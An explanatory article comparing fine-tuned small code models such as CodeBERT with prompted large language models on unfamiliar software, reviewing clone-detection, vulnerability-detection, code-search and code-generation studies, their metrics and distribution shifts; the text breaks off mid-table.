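# Small fine-tuned code models and zero-shot large language models on unseen software

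## The two approaches and what counts as unseen software

Developers use automated tools to look for security flaws, duplicated code and other properties of programs that are tedious to check by hand. Many newer tools are neural networks pretrained on large collections of source code, and researchers adapt these networks to a task in two main ways. One is to train a small code model further on labelled examples of the task. Such a model has roughly 100 to 250 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The other is to describe the task in a written instruction to a large language model, which usually has billions of parameters.

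Small models trained on one labelled dataset often score very well on held-out samples of that dataset and much worse on other software. A large language model given only an instruction has no such dataset to overfit, and in some experiments its score drops far less on unfamiliar code. In other experiments, the small models still score higher, or both approaches do badly. The results depend largely on how researchers define unfamiliar code and which score they report.

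### Training a small code model as a classifier

CodeBERT is the small code model used most often in these experiments. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained its 125 million parameters on functions from public GitHub repositories in six programming languages, about 2.1 million of them with documentation and 6.4 million without. This stage, called pretraining, needs no human labels. It hides 15% of the tokens (words, names and symbols) in a function and its documentation, then adjusts the network's weights so that it predicts them better. In a second task, simple generators swap some tokens for plausible alternatives, and the network classifies each token as original or replaced. The resulting network turns a piece of code into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects how its tokens fit together, but it has not yet been trained to judge whether code is insecure or duplicated.

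Fine-tuning trains a small model to classify code as vulnerable or not. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) added a classification layer to each small model, which converts the model's vector into two scores, one for "vulnerable" and one for "not vulnerable". They then trained the whole network on labelled functions. After each batch, the training algorithm compared the scores with the labels and slightly adjusted every weight, in both the original model and the new layer, to reduce the error. One of their training sets held 5,431 vulnerable and 5,431 non-vulnerable functions, and training made ten passes over it. The finished model only labels functions and doesn't explain its labels. It relies on whatever features separated the classes in the training set, which can include shortcuts, features that predict the label in one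 dataset but aren't the reason the label is correct.

Other small models differ mainly in their pretraining. UniXcoder's includes flattened syntax trees, GraphCodeBERT's includes the flow of data between variables, and PDBERT's includes predicting which statements and values depend on which others.

### Prompting a large language model

Most large language models are pretrained to predict the next token from the ones before it. Since a question and its answer are also text, a user can ask for a classification in words, without changing the model's weights. Li and colleagues opened their prompts with "You are a code security expert who excels at detecting vulnerabilities", then asked "Is the following function vulnerable? Please answer Yes or No" and pasted in the function.

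A prompt like this, with an instruction but no labelled examples, is called zero-shot. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of worked examples. The distinction goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, which separated the settings by the number of demonstrations in the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces the usual illustration, in which the zero-shot prompt just asks for the French for "cheese" and the few-shot prompt first lists "sea otter", "peppermint" and "plush giraffe" with their translations. Li and colleagues' few-shot prompts included two vulnerable functions and their two repaired versions, each with the right answer.

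A few-shot prompt contains a little task data, and the choice of examples can affect the answers, although researchers often group zero-shot and few-shot use together as "prompting". Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) gave every large model one positive and one negative example in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, so their results are evidence about few-shot use.

Model size and method of adaptation are separate variables. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned CodeBERT and models of 7 billion parameters, and they both fine-tuned and prompted GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues prompted models of up to 34 billion parameters and also fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Small models can also be tested without fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues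 tested CodeBERT "zero-shot" by having it fill in a hidden token with its weights fixed. An experiment that compares a fine-tuned CodeBERT with a prompted GPT-4 changes both size and method, so it cannot show which one caused the difference in scores.

### Clone detection and vulnerability detection

Two yes-or-no tasks supply most of the evidence. In clone detection the input is a pair of code snippets, and the question is whether they do the same thing. Copies with small edits are syntactic clones, which token matching can usually find. Semantic clones share a function but not a form. Kitsios and colleagues give the example of two ways to compute the nth Fibonacci number, which in Java might look like this:

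```java
int fibRecursive(int n) {
    return n < 2 ? n : fibRecursive(n - 1) + fibRecursive(n - 2);
}

int fibIterative(int n) {
    int a = 0, b = 1;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int next = a + b;
        a = b;
        b = next;
    }
    return a;
}
```

This pair should be labelled "clone", while either function paired with one that sorts an array should be labelled "not a clone". By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so every detector is an approximation. To fine-tune CodeBERT for this task, researchers join the two snippets with a separator token and classify the vector the model produces for the pair. The standard dataset is BigCloneBench. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distributes a version whose 901,028 training pairs and 415,416 test pairs come from only 9,134 Java fragments.

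In vulnerability detection the input is usually a single function, and the question is whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The difference between a flawed function and a safe one can be a single character. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, show the repair of a Linux flaw listed as CVE-2025-37791 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities):

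```c
// before the repair: vulnerable
ethtool_cmis_page_init(&page_data, 0, offset, sizeof(rpl));

// after the repair: patched
ethtool_cmis_page_init(&page_data, 0, offset, sizeof(*rpl));
```

Here `rpl` is a pointer, the memory address of a reply. `sizeof(rpl)` is the size of the address, and `sizeof(*rpl)` is the size of the reply. With the wrong size, the kernel can write past the end of the reply and corrupt neighbouring memory. The versions of a function before and after such a repair form a vulnerable and patched pair. They have nearly identical text but opposite labels, so they are a hard test for any model that relies on surface features.

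### Ways in which test code can differ

Test samples are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data and were prepared in the same way. They are out-of-distribution if they differ systematically from the training data. Devign, a dataset of 27,318 C functions, had no official test set, so Lu and colleagues shuffled it and set aside 10% for testing. Because the split was random, that test set is in-distribution. A model's drop is its in-distribution score minus its out-of-distribution score, in percentage points.

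Five kinds of difference, or shift, matter most for the comparison of the two approaches:

- A new project. All of Devign comes from two programs, QEMU and FFmpeg. Linux and Chromium have their own naming habits and internal libraries.
- A later date. Ding and colleagues sorted functions by the date of the code change they came from, trained on the oldest 80% and tested on the newest 10%. With a random split, a model may train on the repaired version of a function and then face the older, flawed version in the test.
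- New functionality. Kitsios and colleagues trained clone detectors on 22 of 23 functionalities, such as sorting an array or copying a file, and tested them on the one left out.
- A new language, as when a detector trained on Java has to handle C.
- A new labelling method, under which the same code can receive a different label.

The shift in labelling is the least obvious of these. Lu and Lagaisse compared four datasets. Juliet consists of synthetic snippets with known flaws, and people labelled Devign by hand. BigVul labels a function vulnerable if a security repair in the project's history changed it. ICVul adds steps to trace the change that introduced each flaw and to discard suspicious records. If a developer fixes a flaw in one function and tidies up another in the same commit (a recorded set of changes), BigVul labels the old versions of both as vulnerable. Ding and colleagues used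 a stricter rule, under which a function qualifies only if the repair changed nothing else or the public description of the flaw points to it. A model that follows one rule will be marked wrong under the other, even where it handles the code consistently. Shifts also tend to occur together, since moving from Devign to BigVul changes the projects, dates and labels at once.

Some studies divide the differences more finely. *CodeS* (2022), an early benchmark for the problem, includes shifts in who wrote the code, how often particular tokens occur and what syntactic structures appear. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how performance changes under several such shifts for five fine-tuned models, including CodeBERT. The changes varied widely. On a task of finding Python code from a description,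 a token shift cut the ranking score by 30 to 41 points. A syntax shift cut accuracy by 13 to 16 points on one Python classification dataset but raised it by 1 to 2 points on another. Newer programs were slightly easier to classify than the in-distribution ones. "Out-of-distribution" therefore describes where test data came from, and each experiment has to measure how hard the data are.

### Two meanings of "unseen"

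Software is unseen in a weak sense if no labelled example of it was in the fine-tuning data or the prompt. It is unseen in a stronger sense if it was absent from all the model's training data, including the pretraining data. Kitsios and colleagues explicitly use the weaker sense. They call a functionality unseen if the model has not learned to detect clones of it, even if code that implements it was in the pretraining data.

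The two senses of "unseen" can differ widely for a large language model. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the published pretraining data of StarCoder, an open code model, for material from 83 benchmarks and confirmed the matches by hand. They found 508 of 912 BigCloneBench samples (55.7%), but only 7 of about 2,730 from Devign (0.3%). Small models can have the same problem. In *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted to test models on Java interfaces absent from their pretraining data. They pretrained their own models from scratch, at 110 and 125 million parameters, because CodeBERT and CodeT5 might already have been pretrained on the test code.

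Test material in the training data is called contamination, and it can inflate scores. On a set of programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that a StarCoder model with 7 billion parameters solved 4.4% of the leaked problems at the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, because both rates are low and widely copied problems may also be easier. The effect also depends on what leaked. A Fibonacci function in a pretraining corpus is plain text, without labels showing which other functions are its clones. Vulnerability tests are more exposed to contamination because public fixes often come with a message describing the flaw, and a model trained on that message has in effect trained on the answer.

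Most developers of large models do not publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can rarely run the kind of search that Zhou and colleagues did. Researchers usually test instead on material that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. Lu and Lagaisse, for example, collected vulnerabilities disclosed from May 2025 onwards and chose language models released before then. Such models are less likely to have trained on the vulnerability reports than on the flawed code, which may have been in a public repository for years before anyone reported it.

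### The scores

Imagine a detector that checks 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, with these results:

| | Flagged as vulnerable | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 190 (false positives) | 760 (true negatives) | 950 |

The common scores all follow from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable: 30 / (30 + 190) = 13.6%.
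- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags: 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%.
- The true negative rate is the share of non-vulnerable functions that it leaves alone: 760 / (760 + 190) = 80%.
- F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 22.2%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate: (60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%.

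Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 79% in this example. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 95% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss. Precision and F1 also change with the base rate, the share of samples that are truly positive (5% here), even if the detector stays the same. The same formulas apply to clone detection, with "clone" as the positive answer.

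None of these scores shows whether a detector responds to the flaw itself, so Ding and colleagues introduced a test that pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version. Each pair has four possible outcomes: the detector labels both versions correctly, calls both vulnerable, calls both benign, or swaps the labels. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs with both labels right. Suppose the 50 vulnerable functions in the table each have a patched version, and the detector also flags the patched version of 24 of the 30 it caught. Only 6 pairs are then fully correct, a pair accuracy of 12%, although recall is still 60%. Labeling each function by an independent coin toss would give an average pair accuracy of 25%.

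*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, keeps the pair test's four outcomes but puts both versions of a function in one zero-shot prompt and asks for both labels at once. The model can then compare the versions directly, which it cannot do when it is given each one separately, so pair accuracies from the two set-ups are not interchangeable.

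## Clone detection on functionalities absent from training

Kitsios and colleagues measured how far clone detectors' F1 scores fall when the functionality under test, such as sorting an array, is missing from their labelled examples. Scores fell by an average of 31 points for three trained detectors and 3 points for three prompted large language models. The two averages cover different tests, but they are the clearest evidence that prompted models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar code. CodeBERT still scored highest on new functionalities.

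### How BigCloneBench favours familiar functionalities

BigCloneBench covers a chosen list of functionalities. Search rules written for each functionality found candidate methods in about 25,000 open-source Java projects, and people then judged whether each candidate implemented it. Two methods that implement the same functionality form a clone pair, and each of them forms a non-clone pair with any candidate that was rejected for that functionality. The number of clone pairs therefore grows with the square of the number of methods that implement a functionality, so 3,000 methods that copy files yield about 4.5 million pairs.

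The larger release of the dataset covers 43 functionalities, but Copy File makes up 54% of its clone pairs and 70% of its non-clone pairs. Many researchers use a subset of 20,000 clone and 20,000 non-clone pairs. Kitsios and colleagues found that Copy File accounts for 60% of the pairs in that subset, and the three most common functionalities account for 90%. Only ten functionalities have ten pairs or more.

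Researchers usually divide these pairs at random into training and test sets, so nine in ten test pairs come from the three functionalities that dominate training. A network could score well by recognising typical file-copying code in both methods, without learning a general way to compare what programs do. Kitsios and colleagues reviewed nine leading detectors, all of which had been developed using random splits.

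Developers often need to find clones of something new. Microsoft, for example, has searched its code for copies of newly discovered vulnerable snippets, and one search found three more places with a similar memory error. Training sets could not have included labelled clones of these flaws before anyone had discovered them.

Doubts about random splits predate the current language models. According to Kitsios and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained two detectors in 2021 on one seventh of the problems in a collection of C programs and got weak results on the rest. A year later, Arshad and colleagues trained CodeBERT on BigCloneBench, tested it on another dataset and reported that F1 fell by 41%.

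In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) tested generalization using only BigCloneBench data. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on the CodeXGLUE version of the benchmark and reached an F1 of 94.4 on that version's test set. F1 fell to 68.3 on pairs from the larger release that shared no snippet with the training or validation data, and to 49.0 when the functionalities were also new. Some of the original score seems to have come from familiar snippets as well as familiar functionalities.

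All of that loss was in recall, which fell from 95.8% to 52.4% and then 32.7%. Precision rose from 93% to about 98% on both new sets, but this is weak evidence of skill because about 97% of the pairs in the larger release are clones, so flagging pairs at random would also give about 97% precision there. The separation by functionality was imperfect because Sonnekalb and colleagues could recover the functionality of only about 60% of the CodeXGLUE examples.

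### Three tests of trained detectors

To stop Copy File from dominating the dataset, Kitsios and colleagues drew 100 clone pairs and 100 non-clone pairs from every functionality that had enough of both. Twenty-three functionalities qualified, which gave a balanced set of 4,600 pairs.

Kitsios and colleagues trained three detectors that represent code in different ways. CodeBERT, the only pretrained small code model of the three, reads the two snippets as text. ASTNN cuts each program's syntax tree into small subtrees, encodes them and passes the sequence through a recurrent network. CodeGrid places the tokens on a grid that preserves the layout of the code and analyses the grid as if it were an image. They trained only CodeBERT's last layer, to avoid overfitting on so little data.

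Each detector went through three tests:

- **One functionality held out.** The detector trains on 22 functionalities and faces the remaining one. The experiment repeats this 23 times and averages the scores.
- **BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench.** The detector trains on all 23 functionalities. The test set contains 1,000 clone pairs, each made of two correct answers to the same Stack Overflow question, and 1,000 non-clone pairs that combine answers to different questions.
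- **SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench.** The same two datasets swap roles.

The table gives F1 scores in percent, with accuracy in brackets for the new tests. The scores on familiar functionalities come from earlier papers.

| Detector | Familiar functionalities | One held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
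| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

The nine drops average 31.1 points, which matches the published figure. The published maximum of 48 points is CodeGrid's drop in the last column, but ASTNN drops 51.1 points in that column.

The average drop combines a moderate loss in one setting with a complete failure in the other. When one functionality is held out, the mean drop is 19.0 points, and CodeBERT's is only 9.5. When the dataset changes, the mean drop is 37.1 points and every accuracy is between 48% and 53%, which is about chance level because half the pairs are clones.

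F1 partly hides this failure. A program that always answered "clone" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7, higher than any of the six cross-dataset scores. ASTNN found 96% of the clones in SemanticCloneBench but only 37% in the reverse test. Its F1 differs so much between the two tests because it answered "clone" more often in the first, although it did no better than chance in either. CodeBERT's published precision of 96.1% and recall of 49.9% on SemanticCloneBench are consistent with its accuracy only if the two figures are swapped, which means it also answered "clone" almost every time.

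A new dataset differs in more than its functionalities. Kitsios and colleagues argue that coding style should matter little, because both datasets include code from many authors and kinds of software. But the labelling rules also differ, and a detector trained on SemanticCloneBench sees only 2,000 pairs. The held-out test is therefore a better measure of how much new functionality alone lowers performance.

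The choice of baseline makes little difference to the average drop. The baseline scores on familiar functionalities come from earlier papers that used other samples of BigCloneBench, which could also have distorted the drops. CodeBERT's 95.0, for instance, comes from a custom subset of 1,000 pairs. Kitsios and colleagues also ran random splits on their own balanced set, where CodeBERT scored 94.0, ASTNN 97.8 and CodeGrid 92.5. Measured from these scores, the average drop is 30.3 points over all nine comparisons and 18.3 with one functionality held out.

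### Prompted models on the same pairs

Kitsios and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, which is a smaller Qwen model trained on the full model's outputs. To limit the cost, they tested these models on 404 pairs drawn at random from the 4,600. Each prompt contained a definition of a clone, one example of a clone pair, one of a non-clone pair, and an instruction to give an explanation before the verdict. The examples had the same functionality as the test pair in the "seen" condition and came from other functionalities in the "unseen" condition.

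| Model | Seen: F1 (accuracy) | Unseen: F1 (accuracy) | F1 drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 (66) | 61 (68) | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 64 (68) | 59 (63) | 5 |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 70 (70) | 68 (68) | 2 |

The average drop is 3 points, which is hard to tell from noise. With 404 pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, although testing the same pairs in both conditions narrows the margin for the difference. Llama's accuracy rose slightly on unseen functionalities.

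The prompted models were not tested on a change of dataset in this experiment, so the fair comparison is between their 3-point drop and the fine-tuned models' 19-point drop with one functionality held out. CodeBERT alone dropped 9.5 points. The prompted models still lose less, but the gap is much narrower than in the headline comparison of 31 points against 3.

"Seen" also means different things for the two approaches. Holding out a functionality removes 200 labelled pairs from a detector's training data, whereas for a prompted model it changes two example pairs in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. A small drop in the prompted model's performance may therefore show only that the two examples have little effect on its answers. The experiment also gives no zero-shot score.

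CodeBERT's scores dropped more than the prompted models' on functionalities absent from its training, but they remained higher. It reached an F1 of 85.5 and an accuracy of 82.3%, while the best prompted model reached 68 on both. A team with labelled clones from similar code would have done better with CodeBERT. When the only labels came from SemanticCloneBench, the prompted models did better, with 63% to 68% accuracy on the BigCloneBench pairs, compared with 51% to 52% for the trained detectors.

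### Disagreement about what a clone is

The prompted models' low scores on BigCloneBench are partly due to its labels. The dataset counts two methods as clones if both implement the same listed functionality, whatever else they do. A method that copies a local file therefore counts as a clone of one that opens a connection to a server, copies a file there and closes the connection. Under a stricter definition, two clones must share their main or only purpose. Kitsios and colleagues report that when Krinke and colleagues applied this definition to 100 Copy File clones, 86% no longer qualified.

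OpenJudge, a collection of solutions to 104 C programming problems, fits the strict definition because each program was written to solve one problem. The same prompted models scored between 95 and 99 F1 on it, but Kitsios and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorized these exercises from their pretraining data.

Zero-shot tests show the same contrast between datasets. In *Towards Understanding the Capability of Large Language Models on Code Clone Detection*, Dou, Shan and colleagues (2023) found that, of the detectors they compared, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the best recall and accuracy on almost all clone types in BigCloneBench. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested three prompts from that study and one from another on BigCloneBench and on CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest solutions. Their two Java samples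 each had 700 clone and 700 non-clone pairs and the same distribution of textual similarity, so neither was harder merely because its clones looked less alike.

All five models did worse on BigCloneBench than on CodeNet. OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored up to 94.3 F1 on CodeNet, fell by an average of 52 points across the four prompts. GPT-4o fell by 42 and Llama 3.1 8B by 10. In a second sample from each dataset, Zhu and colleagues looked separately at the clones that shared the least text. With its best prompt, o3-mini found 90% of these in CodeNet but only about 1 of 140 in BigCloneBench.

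Differences between prompts suggest that the labels are one cause of the fall in scores. The largest average fall, 44 points, came with a prompt based on the strict definition, that the programs "solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs". Many pairs labelled as clones in BigCloneBench don't meet that definition. The other three prompts were worded more loosely, in terms of clones or similarity, and their average falls were 17 to 26 points. Wording also affected scores within a single dataset. On CodeNet, Mistral 7B scored 47.4 with the strict prompt and 93.4 with one of the looser ones.

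Fine-tuning gives CodeBERT thousands of examples of how BigCloneBench labels clones, which a short instruction may not convey. Part of CodeBERT's lead on that dataset therefore comes from learning its labeling rule. This is useful to a team that wants to find clones in that broad sense, but it does not show that CodeBERT is better at recognizing what programs do.

### Contrastive training and prompting

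The failure of the trained detectors on a new dataset also depended on how they had learned. Kitsios and colleagues repeated the tests with contrastive learning, a method from tasks such as face verification, where a system must compare the faces of people absent from its training data. The network first turns each snippet into its own vector. Training then adjusts the distance between the two vectors instead of fitting a classifier to the pair. Each pair contributes to the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as follows:

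*loss = y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, m − d)²*

Here *y* is 1 for a clone pair and 0 for a non-clone pair, *d* is the distance between the vectors, and *m* is a margin, which worked best at 0.5. Training minimises half the average of this quantity over all pairs. Two clones at a distance of 0.6 contribute 0.6² = 0.36, so training pulls them together. Two non-clones at a distance of 0.2 contribute (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09, so training pushes them apart. Non-clones at least 0.5 apart contribute nothing. The trained detector classifies a pair as clones if the cosine similarity of their vectors, a measure of how closely their directions agree, is at least 0.5.

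| Detector with contrastive training | One held out: F1 (accuracy) | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 85.7 (82.6) | 84.1 (84.8) | 67.6 (67.1) |
| ASTNN | 73.6 (70.6) | 70.7 (62.3) | 68.3 (58.2) |
| CodeGrid | 75.6 (70.3) | 64.4 (51.3) | 67.2 (64.0) |

F1 rose by about 9 points on average, and the largest gain was ASTNN's 26 points in the last column. The more important result is CodeBERT's on SemanticCloneBench, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 84.8% with the same pretrained model and labelled pairs. Neither its size nor its training data therefore made its earlier collapse on that dataset unavoidable. In the reverse direction, contrastive CodeBERT reached 67.1% accuracy on BigCloneBench pairs, level with the better of the prompted models.

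The remedy had uneven effects. CodeGrid still performed at chance on SemanticCloneBench. In the test with one functionality held out, only CodeGrid showed a statistically significant improvement. ASTNN's F1 fell from 77.3 to 73.6 in that test, but the drop could be noise.

To investigate ASTNN's result, Kitsios and colleagues read 40 Copy File pairs that the ordinary version had labelled correctly and the contrastive version had not. In 37 of them, the contrastive version had missed a labelled clone, but 33 of those 37 were not clones under the strict definition. In one pair, the first method copied a file and the second also imported a security certificate. The contrastive version had apparently learned a narrower definition of a clone than the one used for the labels, which lowered its score.

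For the language models, Kitsios and colleagues built a similar contrast into the prompt. The ordinary prompt gave a clone pair and a non-clone pair as examples, using unrelated snippets. In the contrastive prompt, the two pairs shared one snippet, to show what separates a clone of that snippet from a non-clone. On unseen functionalities, F1 rose from 61 to 66 for Llama and from 59 to 62 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's rise from 68 to 69 was not significant.

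Accuracy changed by only one point for each model. Llama's recall rose from 50% to 60% while its precision fell from 78% to 73%, and GPT-4o shifted in the same way. The prompt thus mainly made these two models answer "clone" more often, which tends to raise F1.

### Results from 2026

Studies from 2026 add newer models and other kinds of unfamiliar code, but none of the three below repeats the test with held-out functionalities.

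Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, rewrote one snippet in each pair without changing its functionality. They used up to 51 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables, turning one kind of loop into another or inserting code with no effect. They tested the zero-shot prompted models and CodeBERT on separate samples, so small differences between the two approaches mean little.

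| Model | Google Code Jam: original F1 | Rewritten | BigCloneBench: original F1 | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 94.1 | 19.9 | 94.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2 | 73.2 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.5 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 14.8 |

On the contest programs from Google Code Jam, the prompted models lost far less than CodeBERT and scored well above it, but they were hardly robust, with drops of 26 and 41 points. On BigCloneBench, CodeBERT lost more than GPT-OSS but still scored far above both prompted models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, so greater size alone has not been enough to match CodeBERT on this dataset.

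*Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues, 2026) trained CodeBERT without non-clone pairs. The loss pulls the vectors of clones together. To keep the vectors from all becoming identical, it also requires each number in the vector to vary across examples and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information.

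Marchezan and colleagues trained one version of their small detector only on Python clones written by language models, then tested it on other languages from GPTCloneBench, a dataset of clones generated with GPT-3. Its best F1 was 92.5 on C#, above 80 on Java and slightly above 70 on C. A zero-shot DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion parameters scored 90.0 on C#, 87.9 on Java and 71.5 on C. The small model was roughly competitive on languages absent from its fine-tuning data. The comparison somewhat favours it, because its scores are the highest across all similarity thresholds, and a user without labelled test data would not know which threshold to pick. Their detector checked about 44,000 pairs in less than ten minutes, while the language models took dozens of hours.

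Neither approach did well on GPTCloneBench in *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026). On 10,000 Java pairs, CodeBERT fine-tuned on BigCloneBench scored 45.0 F1 and zero-shot Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 45.4. Half the pairs were clones, and Qwen's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 48%, so it did no better than guessing. However, Marchezan and colleagues found that all three prompted models had a precision of about 99% on Java pairs from the same benchmark. Part of the failure may therefore come from how Roy and colleagues sampled or paired the snippets, and the near tie is weak evidence of which approach generalizes better.

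In their clearer result, UniXcoder fine-tuned on BigCloneBench fell from 94.0 F1 on Java pairs to 26.9 on pairs of one Java and one Python program. As a remedy, they fine-tuned a second copy on Java–Python pairs and merged the two. Merging calculates how fine-tuning changed each copy's weights, resolves cases where a weight moved in opposite directions, and adds the combined changes to the original model. Without further training, the merged model scored 89.0 on Java pairs and 83.9 on Java–Python pairs. A team can therefore use one detector instead of two, but it still needs labelled pairs of each kind.

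## Code search and code generation across projects and companies

Clone and vulnerability detection are yes-or-no classification tasks, while code search ranks candidates and code generation writes new code. Results on search and generation can therefore show whether the prompted models' smaller performance losses on unfamiliar clones extend beyond classification. The main studies date from 2023 and have mixed results. Newer models have long since replaced the language models they tested, so the scores are mostly of historical interest.

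### Matching and ranking in code search

A developer who searches for "read a CSV file into a list" wants a function that does that. Researchers test code search models in two ways. In matching, the model receives one description and one snippet and predicts whether they match. In ranking, it receives one description and many snippets and sorts the snippets by relevance.

Diera, Dahou and colleagues (2023), in *GenCodeSearchNet*, tested both on unfamiliar code. Their matching test has equal numbers of right and wrong pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their ranking test mixes the right snippet with 99 random ones and reports the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

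*MRR = average of 1 / r over all queries*

Here *r* is the rank of the correct snippet. A correct snippet ranked first contributes 1, and one ranked fourth contributes 0.25. A random order would give an MRR of about 0.05.

They fine-tuned three small models on 251,820 Python functions and their documentation, with one random wrong pair for every right one. The test sets differ from this training data in several ways:

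- **Renamed Python.** Placeholders replace the names of functions and variables.
- **Web queries.** Real Bing searches replace the documentation, and the code is still Python.
- **Other languages.** The code is in Go, Java, JavaScript, Ruby or PHP.
- **R scripts.** The 1,070 pairs come from statistical analyses in social science and psychology, so both the language and the subject are new.

For comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the matching test with a zero-shot prompt. OpenAI's Ada 2 and a 110-million-parameter version of CodeT5+, two embedding models that turn text or code into vectors, did the ranking test without fine-tuning or instructions. The table gives matching accuracy, then MRR.

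| Model | Renamed Python | Web queries | Other languages | R scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 88.6% / 0.42 | 97.6% / 0.11 | 90.6% / 0.09 | 96.1% / 0.03 |
| CodeT5+, fine-tuned | 90.0% / 0.28 | 97.7% / 0.05 | 87.3% / 0.06 | 90.6% / 0.06 |
| CodeT5+, not fine-tuned | – / 0.85 | – / 0.80 | – / 0.82 | – / 0.63 |
| Ada 2 | – / 0.83 | – / 0.94 | – / 0.89 | – / 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.9% / – | 32.8% / – | 58.8% / – | 62.7% / – |

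The fine-tuned models matched descriptions to code well even in new languages, while GPT-3.5 averaged 56%, barely above chance. When ranking snippets, the fine-tuned models did little better than random on most of the unfamiliar sets, whereas the embedding models usually put the right snippet first or second.

These results do not show that large language models rank code better than small ones, because GPT-3.5 was not tested on ranking. The 100 snippets would not fit in its prompt, and comparing them one at a time would have cost too much. The untuned CodeT5+ is also a small code model, already pretrained to match text with code. Its MRR, averaged over the three kinds of shift, fell from 0.73 to 0.08 after fine-tuning.

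Diera and colleagues attribute this collapse to overfitting, but their two sets of scores are hard to reconcile. Both tests used random wrong snippets, and the ranking test sorted candidates by the same matching score. With 96% accuracy on R scripts, CodeBERT can have labeled at most about 8% of the wrong pairs as matches. Only about eight of the 99 wrong snippets should have ranked above the right one, giving an MRR of at least 0.11. The reported MRR is 0.025, worse than a random order would give. An error in how the ranking test scored or sorted the candidates could explain part of the failure.

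The rewriting experiments of Shi and colleagues give better evidence that fine-tuned search models are fragile. Besides the large losses on Python, changes to tokens cut the MRR of five fine-tuned models by 12 to 20 points on Java. Changes to syntax made little difference. The models seem to rely heavily on words shared by the description and the code.

*CORE-Bench* (2026) includes a harder test of code search, in which a model reads a report of a software problem and has to find the code that needs editing. Two specialised embedding models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters scored only 17.0 and 22.4 out of 100 on a ranking score. A high MRR against 99 random snippets is thus a poor guide to how well a model would search a real project.

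### New companies, projects and folders

In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023) asked how much performance a model loses when it is used on another company's code. They grouped JavaScript functions from GitHub by organisation, project and folder, and removed groups from the test data if they also appeared in the training data. This left 8 organisations, 15 projects and 10 folders with enough functions to test.

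The models had to summarise functions in words and write functions from their descriptions. The 700-million-parameter version of CodeT5 was fine-tuned on 8, 16 or 32 examples. ChatGPT and Codex, an early OpenAI code model, received up to eight examples in the prompt.

Each model was tested twice on the same tasks, once with examples from the project under test and once with examples from elsewhere. The difference between the two scores measures how much performance drops without local examples. The table shows the results for new projects with eight examples. BLEU scores summaries by counting the word sequences they share with the developer's own text. CodeBLEU scores code and also compares syntax and data flow.

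| Model and task | Instruction only | Examples from elsewhere | Examples from the project | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, summaries | – | 4.4 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| Codex, summaries | 1.5 | 6.8 | 19.0 | 12.2 |
| ChatGPT, summaries | 5.5 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| CodeT5, code | – | 14.2 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Codex, code | 5.7 | 17.5 | 24.6 | 7.2 |

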